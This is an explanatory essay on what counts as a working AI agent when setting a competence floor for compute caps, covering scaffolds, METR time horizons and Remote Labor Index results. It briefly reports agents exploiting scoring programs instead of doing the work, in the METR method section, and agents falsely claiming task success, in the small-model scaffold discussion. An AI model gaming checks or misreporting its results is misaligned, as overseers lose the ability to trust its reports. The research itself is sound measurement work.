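# What counts as a working AI agent when looking for the minimum competence agency requires

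## What is a competence floor, and why does locating one require a definition of a working agent?

A language model is a computer program that produces text, one fragment at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its predictions improve. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inference compute is the arithmetic needed to run the finished model.

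A language model by itself only returns text. To let it act, engineers put it inside a second program called a scaffold (many papers call it a "harness"), and the two together are a language-model agent. The scaffold gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model replies with an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the run reaches a limit.

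Some proposals for governing AI would let people use models as tools, to answer questions and do bounded pieces of work, but would prevent systems that pursue long tasks by themselves. These proposals are motivated by fear of loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and control is hard or impossible to regain. One way to enforce such a tool-only regime is a compute cap, a legal limit on training compute and, in some versions, on inference compute.

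A cap on training compute regulates agents indirectly, by limiting how competent models can become. It relies on the assumption that below some level of general competence, the competence floor, no scaffold yields a working agent. Scaffolds are ordinary software, some only a few thousand lines long, and anyone can write a new one years after a model's training has ended, so the assumption has to hold even for scaffolds that nobody has written yet. Locating the floor also requires a definition of "working", and the usual definitions of an agent give little help with that.

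### What current definitions leave out

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Each agent consists of a model, tools and instructions, and runs in a loop until it meets an exit condition. The word "accomplish" suggests success, and the guide adds that an agent should act reliably and consistently. But it gives no success rate, and its exit conditions include errors and reaching the maximum number of turns. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* goes a little further by saying that agents "can carry complex tasks end-to-end", but it doesn't give a success rate either.

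Anthropic's *Building effective agents* defines an agent as a system in which the model chooses the next step, unlike a workflow, where code written in advance determines it. When Anthropic studied agents in use in early 2026, it adopted an even less demanding definition, under which an agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions. The choice was partly practical, because Anthropic sells access to its models and sees little of how customers build their agents.

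Academic definitions have more parts, but they also don't require an agent to accomplish anything. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines an agent as a compound software system that includes at least one AI model and takes actions within an environment. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) requires an agent to perceive, keep track of state, decide, act and adjust to feedback in pursuit of a goal. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* relies entirely on structure, scoring the scaffold's code against a taxonomy without running the agent. This method is cheap and safe, but it cannot show whether the agent gets anything done.

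Brinnae Bent, a researcher at Duke University, sets three minimum requirements for an agent in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025). An agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and maintain some representation of the state of things that persists between interactions. Systems that meet all three requirements then receive a grade of threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (consistent operation over time through memory), learning and adaptation, and autonomy.

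Bent grades a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, at threshold for its simple sensors and single goal. It reaches intermediate for temporal coherence, because it stores maps and its cleaning history, and for autonomy, because it can return to its charger. None of these grades depends on how well it cleans. Bent's history of the term does include a measure of success, in a 1993 vocabulary that listed "successful", the extent to which an agent accomplishes its task, separately from "capable", which meant only that the agent had the means to act.

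The dimensions have since grown into a catalogue of published metrics, which *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) calls the Agent Compendium. Many of these metrics measure degree. Loop rate, for instance, is one minus the ratio of distinct actions or states to total steps, so an agent that takes 100 steps but only 20 distinct actions has a loop rate of 0.8. Fault robustness is the agent's accuracy when tools time out or return errors, divided by its accuracy in normal conditions. Because it is a ratio, an agent that solves 2% of its tasks in both conditions gets a perfect score.

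Some entries do set thresholds. One set requires an agent's plan to have about as many steps as a reference plan, and requires the agent to use earlier information correctly in at least 95% of the steps that need it on short tasks and 70% on long ones. These thresholds measure how an agent works. The closest thing to a threshold for results is a scale for general AI that Morris and colleagues devised in 2023, where "competent" means performing at least as well as the median skilled adult. That definition doesn't specify how much help the system may have or what software may surround it.

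The choice of definition can determine whether the same product counts as a working agent. In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described an agent as something like an intern one would hire, and concluded that the agents of the day "just don't work" and needed about another decade. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (an LLM is a large language model), and he replied that good coding agents already existed by that definition. He also agreed that nothing fit to replace a human employee would appear that year, so the two disagreed mainly about what an agent must be able to do to count as working.

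### A loop that finishes nothing

The clearest examples of agents that do not work are built on small models. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a test of 18 tasks, such as cleaning a dataset, fixing a bug or planning a software release. For each task, the agent had to produce files that a program could check, and it received a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A Gemma model with about two billion parameters averaged 0.271, 0.247 and 0.017 under three publicly available scaffolds. Of those 54 runs, 31 scored zero and 53 stopped within two minutes, although the time limit was at least ninety minutes.

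Each of these systems was a language model with tools in a loop, directed by its own outputs. Bent's requirements would exclude some of the runs, since a model that never calls a tool has no effect on its environment. Under one of the scaffolds, 21 of 72 runs across four models had no tool calls. But a run in which the model opens the folder, writes half a file and reports success fully meets the loop definitions, and arguably Bent's three requirements too.

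Larger models tend to fail in the opposite way. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on 642 programming tasks. The median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful run with the same model and scaffold, so persistence is poor evidence that an agent works.

### What a usable definition must fix

To say that an agent works, one has to settle four things: the set of tasks, the success rate required on them, the human help allowed, and the scaffold and inference budget. With these in place the floor has an exact meaning. Let R be the success rate of a model of competence c on task set T, with scaffold s, human help h and inference budget b, and let p be the required rate. Then

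floor(T, p, h, b) = the smallest c at which the best permitted scaffold s gives R ≥ p.

An invented example shows how much each item in the definition matters. Suppose a firm wants an agent to reconcile invoices. Each job takes ten steps, and a single uncorrected error spoils it. The firm can choose a small model that gets each step right 93% of the time, a medium one at 97% or a large one at 99.5%. Errors are independent, so the small model's chance of a correct job is 0.93 to the tenth power, or 48%. The first row of the table gives the firm's starting definition, and each later row changes one item in it.

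| Definition of "works" | Small | Medium | Large | Least capable model that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, half of jobs correct, no help, plain scaffold | 48% | 74% | 95% | Medium |
| Required success rate becomes 90% | 48% | 74% | 95% | Large |
| Jobs take 40 steps | 5% | 30% | 82% | Large |
| A clerk repairs all errors after step five | 70% | 86% | 98% | Small |
| The scaffold detects and repairs half of all errors | 70% | 86% | 98% | Small |

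The models are the same in every row, yet the floor moves across the whole range. The last two rows give the same result because automatic checking can replace a human checker. A definition that forbids human help but doesn't mention scaffolds therefore leaves the floor undetermined.

The inference budget belongs on the list because it affects how often a model succeeds. In cybersecurity tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), each doubling of the tokens (text fragments) a model could use per attempt raised its success rate by about the same number of percentage points. A model that misses the bar at one budget may clear it at eight times that budget.

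*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reverses this definition by fixing the tasks, the model and the success rate and looking for the simplest scaffold that reaches that rate. It offers the idea as a hypothesis, with little evidence. In one suggestive result, a leading model reportedly solved about 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, using a deliberately minimal scaffold called Mini-SWE-Agent. Strong models seem to need little scaffolding for such work, while weak ones need a great deal. The assumption behind a cap concerns how far scaffolding can make up for a weak model.

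The definition idealises by assuming that models line up on a single scale of competence. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agree when ranking the same models on the same tasks. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.852 on one benchmark to 0.151 on another, with wide uncertainty at the low end. Where agreement is that low, the least competent model that works may differ between scaffolds.

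### Measuring the floor under strong elicitation

Elicitation is the effort that testers spend on prompts, tools and settings to bring out the best a model can do. According to UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, doing it well guards against underestimating models. A small change to a tool can be enough to fix an agent's errors. Anthropic's engineers noticed that their coding agent kept making mistakes with file locations after it moved to another folder. They changed the tool to accept only complete file paths, and the mistakes stopped. A tester who recorded the errors without changing the tool would have blamed the model.

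In Wang and Huang's experiment, the two-billion-parameter model averaged 0.821 under their own scaffold, Mingbird, and at most 0.271 under the three others. Mingbird mainly relies on automatic checks that prevent the model from ending a task when the required files are missing or wrong. On a separate set of tasks, switching off most of these checks lowered the average from 0.861 to 0.710. Putting the same advice into every scaffold's prompt did not close the gap between them. These results call for caution because Wang and Huang wrote both the tasks and the winning scaffold, though Mingbird also came first or tied for first on an outside benchmark.

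Their results also show that the floor changes with the scaffold. If passing means an average score of at least 0.75, the smallest model they tried, with two billion parameters, passes under Mingbird. The smallest model to pass under a scaffold called goose has four billion parameters, and only the 35-billion model passes under one called opencode. Parameter count is a rough proxy for competence, since the 35-billion model fails under goose even though the four-billion model passes.

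Scaffolds matter for stronger models too, although researchers disagree about how much. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected cases from public leaderboards. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of one programming benchmark under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Anthropic's Claude Code. On another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% under a scaffold built for programming and 34% under a general-purpose one. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a much smaller effect. Changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the text consumed per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model completed the one task tested under every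 scaffold, at costs that differed 139-fold.

These findings are consistent if a scaffold mainly affects whether models near the bar succeed and how much models well above it cost to run. Vats and Golev also compared established coding scaffolds with one another on coding work, which is less likely to show large gaps than comparing a specialised scaffold with a general one. Locating a floor depends on the results for models near the bar.

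Testers therefore need to try several scaffolds and keep the best result, as the 2024 guidelines from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, already instruct. Even then, a better scaffold may be found later. *ReCreate* (2026) ran one model on a set of software issues under five scaffolds. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, and the five between them solved 184. The combined figure overstates what the model can do in practice, since nobody knows in advance which scaffold suits which issue, but it shows that a better scaffold could improve on the best single result. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes drawn hidden capabilities out of models long after release. For a fixed definition of a working agent, a measured floor is therefore an upper bound, which later discoveries such as a better scaffold can lower but not raise.

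Even if better scaffolds keep lowering the floor, there is some evidence that one exists, at least for harder tasks. *Three Roles, One Model* (2026) added scaffolding to a small model and sorted the failures before and after. Mechanical failures became rarer, while errors of reasoning and planning rose from 26.4% to 34.2% of all failures. *AgentSynth* (2025) tested models on computer tasks at six levels of difficulty. A better scaffold roughly doubled the weaker models' success at the easiest level, but at the hardest even the best combination had only modest success. Mingbird can split a job among several copies of the model, but only after the model has written a sufficiently detailed plan. The two-billion-parameter model never wrote one in six trials, so the job was never split. Scaffolding can catch a false claim of success more easily than it can supply a plan. These results don't prove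 that no scaffold could do better, which is what establishing a cap would require.

The four criteria worth comparing each emphasize a different part of the definition of a working agent. The 50% time horizon measures how long a task, in skilled-human working time, an agent can complete with a 50% success rate. Success on open-ended work requires tasks that have many acceptable results and need a person to judge them. Operation without supervision limits how much human help the agent can receive. Recovery from unfamiliar obstacles requires tasks that include something neither the model nor the scaffold was prepared for.

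## What does an agent's time horizon measure, and what floor would it set?

METR designed the time horizon to express an agent's ability in a familiar unit, the time a skilled person takes to do the work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. An agent with a one-hour horizon has roughly an even chance of completing software tasks that take a competent programmer an hour.

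METR's time horizon measure specifies nearly everything that a definition of a working agent needs, except the length of the task. METR supplies the tasks, picks the scaffold, and sets the inference budget. The agent must succeed 50% of the time, and nobody helps it during a run. It is hard to choose a task length, and to measure horizons well enough for that choice to be meaningful.

### From stopwatch to curve

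Time Horizon 1.1, the task collection that METR adopted in early 2026, has 228 tasks grouped by similarity into 79 families. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest more than twenty hours. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A program scores each attempt as pass or fail.

METR first times professionals on the tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and work as fast as they can. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If two people need 30 and 120 minutes, the task counts as 60 minutes long, where the ordinary average would be 75. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation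 and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate.

To test an agent, METR's staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold and fix failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. They then run the resulting agent six to eight times on every task in the main set, within a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct those scores.

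Finally, METR fits a logistic curve for each model, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. If t is the task's length in human time and p the chance of success, the curve is

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^b.

The left side is the odds of success. The letters h and b have new meanings here: h is the 50% horizon, because the odds are even when t equals h, and b is the slope, which governs how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With b = 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

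horizon(p) = h(1/p − 1)^(1/b).

METR chooses the h and b that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family so that twenty similar tasks do not dominate the result. To compute the confidence interval, it randomly resamples families, tasks and attempts many times and refits the curve each time.

If the slope b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes has an 80% horizon of 60 × (1/0.8 − 1), or 15 minutes, and a 99% horizon of 60/99 of a minute, or about 36 seconds. With other slopes, the same 50% horizon gives very different 80% and 99% horizons.

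| Slope b | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 min | 30 min | 20 min | 6 min |
| 1 | 60 min | 15 min | 6 min 40 s | 36 s |
| 0.5 | 60 min | 3 min 45 s | 44 s | 0.4 s |

Real models have had fairly shallow slopes. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, recorded METR's first time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a slope of about 0.8, which gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute under the formula.

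That last number is unreliable. METR does not publish 99% horizons, and Thomas Kwa's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) explains why. Measuring one would require around 300 highly varied tasks in every range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. Models also fail very easy tasks more often than the logistic curve predicts. These problems matter for any floor that requires dependable work. Kwa notes that some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and the 98% horizon in the middle row of the table is 73 seconds.

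### From fifty minutes to twenty-seven hours

In March 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes. The horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, then re-estimated several models. The table gives their 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals, and adds the later result for Claude Opus 4.6.

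| Model | First task collection | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | about 720 (320–3,960) |

The new tasks raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55% and lowered that of this version of GPT-4 by 35%, though the models had not changed. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models made progress look faster, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The intervals for the strongest models are wide because few tasks are hard enough to make those models fail, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks.

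*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how quickly these numbers went out of date. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the leading time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 had been measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative but did not take the 12-hour figure literally. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

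On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that doubling rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Newsroom America (2026) noted in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that the update also included work requiring judgement, where models remained weaker. The increase from 12 hours to 27 reflects both better models and a different test. Changing the test can raise the measured horizon substantially by itself, as the 55% jump for GPT-5 showed.

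### Why measure ability in human time at all

Ordinary benchmarks can't compare models of very different ability. Every model from 2019 would score zero on a test that challenges today's models, and today's models would get full marks on a test suited to those older ones. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* argues that measuring tasks by how long they take humans solves this problem, because it puts GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent paragraph, on the same scale as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs. A score of 60% on a benchmark also means little to someone who has never seen the questions, whereas almost anyone can picture an hour of skilled work.

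METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand copies of the model could share them out. Its typical multi-hour task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. An agent cannot complete such work just by being good at isolated steps, so a long time horizon is evidence of the persistence and error correction that the smallest Gemma model's runs lacked.

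Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models on all 228 tasks and found that, over the range as a whole, human time is a good predictor of how hard a software task is for AI. However, when METR tried the same approach on questions about videos, human time had little to do with whether models succeeded.

A bar of "one hour" is attractive to a regulator because it can stay the same when the benchmark changes. METR can retire its tasks and write harder ones, and the bar will still mean the same thing as long as a one-hour task in the new set is about as hard as one in the old set.

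### Whose hour, and on what kind of work

Kwa describes an agent's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a human two hours. METR rejects the common reading that the agent can run by itself for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans, partly because they write code in one go and look up less. An agent can have a long horizon even if its runs are short, and running all night doesn't give it a long horizon if it finishes nothing.

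The professionals in METR's comparison start with no knowledge of the project, and METR likens them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who has maintained the same software for years would often need much less time. If that maintainer, who is the agent's likely user, works twice as fast as the newcomer, an agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take the maintainer one hour.

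The tasks are cleaner than most work because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Ordinary jobs involve other people, partly stated aims and unwritten knowledge. Agents did worse on the messier tasks even in METR's first collection. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* (Transformer, 2026) stresses that no model in the original paper had a success rate above 30% on the messier half. Those models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence of present ability, but the gap in performance between clean and messy tasks is still a reason to doubt that an hour of clean work equals an hour of messy work.

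The kind of work matters as much as how tidy the task is. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A floor of one hour would therefore have to specify the kind of work, since a model could be well above it for programming and well below it for office software.

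*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) criticizes METR's chart by comparing extrapolations from it with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own internal use. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A different comparison, using an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, gave ratios of 133 and 177, which implies internal horizons of about twelve and nine minutes.

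The large numbers in these ratios come from converting the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, into hours. METR did not measure them, and an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours was well beyond what its tasks could reliably measure at the time. Naam acknowledges that the index may not be the ideal basis, and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Even if the conversion inflated the horizons tenfold, the gap would still be more than threefold. A floor calibrated on METR's tasks could be far from the floor for the work people give agents.

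### Half of which tasks?

A 50% success rate can combine tasks an agent always completes with tasks it always fails, rather than reflect an even chance on each task. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the range around its original horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

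Other models show the same pattern as GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the outcomes of runs were independent, with the success rate the curve predicts for a task of that length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures. In METR's data, 83% were.

The difference appears when an agent can retry tasks. Suppose a reliable test can recognise a correct result, and the agent gets three attempts at each task. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would solve 87.5% of them. An agent that always solves one third, never solves another third and has an even chance on the rest would solve 62.5%, and more attempts could never raise that above 67%. When success varies this much between tasks, spending extra inference compute on retries helps less than the 50% single-attempt rate suggests.

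But for someone who learns which tasks fall in the dependable third, GPT-5 was already a dependable agent for a certain kind of two-hour work. Among tasks of the same length, the model meets a demanding definition of "working" on some and fails even the weakest definition on others. This weakens the idea of a floor below which agents do not work. A cap that kept time horizons just under two hours would still allow models that always succeed at some longer tasks.

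### The slope is solid and the level is not

Forecasters mostly want to know how fast horizons are growing, and reanalyses support METR's estimate of that rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. If METR's human times were all off by about as much as professionals ordinarily differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised horizons by 28 to 47%.

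Multiplying every horizon by 2.3 leaves the doubling time the same. Under steady growth, the logarithm of the horizon rises along a straight line, and the multiplication raises that line without changing its slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility of such an error, because METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, and the public data cannot rule this out.

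A forecaster can tolerate an error of a factor of 2.3, which amounts to 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the pace Kinniment and colleagues reported. But a cap is meant to hold competence at a fixed level for years, so if it is set 2.3 times too high, the error lasts as long as the cap does.

In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR showed how much reasonable changes to the analysis can shift the estimated time horizon of Opus 4.6, the strongest model METR had measured by then.

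| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only private tasks and correct for noise | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, giving the model extra successes shortens its 50% horizon. Failures on a few trivial tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% sooner, but the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to more than two hours. Barry considers the correction for noise very uncertain and could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. ErnestScribbler's correction for failed attempts changes the estimate in the opposite direction, so we can't assume that METR's figures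 are too high or too low.

If a law set the threshold for a working agent at a time horizon of eight hours, Opus 4.6 would qualify in the first two rows but not in the other three. If the threshold were one hour, it would qualify in all five. The imprecision doesn't change how models far from the threshold are classified, but a cap has to be set using models close to it.

Nguyen and Fithian dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and estimated the relationship from the data instead. They found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks of about two minutes and tasks of about thirty in METR's collection. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a legislature had to choose between a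 floor of 5 minutes and one of 25, the models that just met each floor would be nearly identical in ability.

Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting each model's estimated ability directly when the hours are in doubt. After rescaling, those abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's improved curve do. METR's chart may therefore track ability well, even though the hours on its vertical axis are less trustworthy. Gregory Lewis goes further in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), arguing that benchmark data may show only which models are better, not by how much.

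A ranking of models might be enough to set a cap. A regulator could pick a reference model, say GPT-4, and try to keep new models from ranking above it. Kwa notes that comparisons between models have somewhat smaller errors than the time horizons themselves, since models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. But someone would still need grounds for believing that the reference model cannot work as an agent, which the time horizons were supposed to provide.

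### One minute, one hour or one day

On the logistic curve, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by the same factor, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from one day to two, so no point on the curve marks where agents begin to work. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found comes closest to marking one, but it could well be a feature of METR's particular tasks. Choosing one length over another has to depend on what people want the agent for.

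Delegation offers one such reason. Suppose that briefing the agent and checking its result take the user m minutes, and that when the agent fails, the user does the whole job, which takes t minutes. Handing the job over saves time on average when p × t is greater than m. With a slope of 1, the chance of success is h/(h + t), so the average saving before overhead is

t × h / (h + t).

This quantity grows with t but never reaches h. So an agent can save its user time only if its horizon is longer than the time spent briefing it and checking its work. If briefing and checking take 30 minutes, an agent with a one-hour horizon breaks even on one-hour tasks and saves time on longer ones. An agent with a 25-minute horizon doesn't break even on tasks of any length.

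On this account, a floor of one minute makes sense where the same instructions are reused and software checks the result. One hour suits work that a person must explain and review with some care, and one day suits work that takes most of a day to review. The calculation is crude because it treats overhead as the same for short and long tasks, ignores the cost of running the model, and assumes that the user is no faster than METR's newcomers. A user who works twice as fast needs an agent with a horizon twice as long. Kwa makes the related point that converting a horizon into a research speed-up requires data on how long people spend prompting, waiting and checking, which are hard to get.

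About three years of development separate the one-minute bar from the bar of an eight-hour working day. The whole confidence interval for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 is above one minute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is estimated at exactly one hour, and o3 is the earliest model in METR's re-estimated results whose whole interval is above one hour. The best estimate for Opus 4.6 is above eight hours, but its interval begins at 5.3 hours. All three bars are below the 27 hours that METR reported in November 2026.

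METR's tasks include no exchanges with a manager or colleagues, so they cannot support another possible argument for the one-day bar, that an employee who needs instructions only once a day counts as working independently. Kwa also says that for very long horizons it is undefined whether the agent would get a manager's usual feedback or none.

The appropriate success rate could also be higher or lower than 50%. A firm that cannot easily check the results may need the 98% horizon, which is a small fraction of the 50% horizon. Where one success is enough, as Lewis observes of scientific breakthroughs, the success rate hardly matters and the relevant horizon is much longer. A model with a one-hour 50% horizon and a slope of 1 should complete one in five four-hour tasks and one in a hundred 99-hour tasks. The last figure is an extrapolation, because METR's collection had no tasks longer than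 30 hours when METR produced most of these curves.

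## How often do agents finish open-ended work to an acceptable standard?

Unlike most of METR's tasks, designing a logo, drawing a floor plan or animating an advertisement has no right answer that a program can check. On open-ended tasks like these, an agent counts as working if the client would accept the result.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, built the *Remote Labor Index* benchmark from jobs that professionals had already done (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They bought samples, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, and filtered them down to 240 projects. Each project consists of the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours. The median price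 was $200, and the whole set was worth $143,991.

An agent receives the brief and the files and works alone. Three people then compare its deliverable with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. This method fixes the tasks and allows no human help, but it leaves open how high the automation rate must be before an agent counts as working.

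The human score on this benchmark is 100% by definition, because every project comes with a professional's successful deliverable. A second freelancer given the same brief would probably fall short of the first on some projects, so an agent could match a typical professional while scoring below 100%.

The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but judges agree easily when nearly everything fails. Two people who each accepted 3% of deliverables at random would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also audited every deliverable that the judges had marked as a success, which is a better safeguard than the agreement rate.

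In October 2025, the best of six agents, a commercial product called Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each reached 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. The six projects Manus completed successfully were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, so they were cheaper than average.

### What the agents got wrong

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations by type of fault, and a deliverable could have several. Of the agents' deliverables, 45.6% were of poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete, including an eight-second video for a client who had wanted eight minutes. Corrupted files affected 17.6%, and 14.8% were inconsistent, for example showing a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

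Many of these failures occurred because agents could not check their own work. An architect would notice a misplaced wall in a drawing, but an agent that reads images poorly or cannot operate the drawing software submits it anyway. The failures were concentrated in projects that need this checking, such as architecture, game development and websites. Agents did better at editing audio, generating logos and advertisements, writing reports and programming interactive charts, where the work is mostly text, code or a single image.

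### From six projects to ninety-nine

The best published automation rate rose more than sixteenfold in a little over a year.

| Date of result | Best agent | Automation rate | Equivalent out of 240 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

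The July figure first appeared as 16.1%. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects, and the rate would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects. The later figure of 15.8% comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The November figure comes from Anthropic's comparison of its new model with others. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports this figure along with scores of about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

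Better models account for only part of the rise, because the evaluators also improved how they ran the agents. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software installed. By July each agent had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a graphics processor where the job needed one. The evaluators also added a second agent to act as a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found this "critic", which addresses agents' failure to check their own work, especially useful. The budget was $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which is three-quarters of the median price of a project.

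These results don't include a score for an October 2025 model under the July set-up, so the two causes are hard to separate. Some of the early models may have been closer to an acceptable standard than 2.5% suggests. Differences between the models tested together in July are easier to attribute to the models themselves, although Fable 5 had three times the budget.

Which agents count as working depends heavily on the automation rate required. At 2%, three of the agents tested in October 2025 already qualify. At 10%, Fable 5 qualifies but Opus 4.8 does not. At 25%, Fable 5.2 is the only model in these comparisons that qualifies, and at 50% none does.

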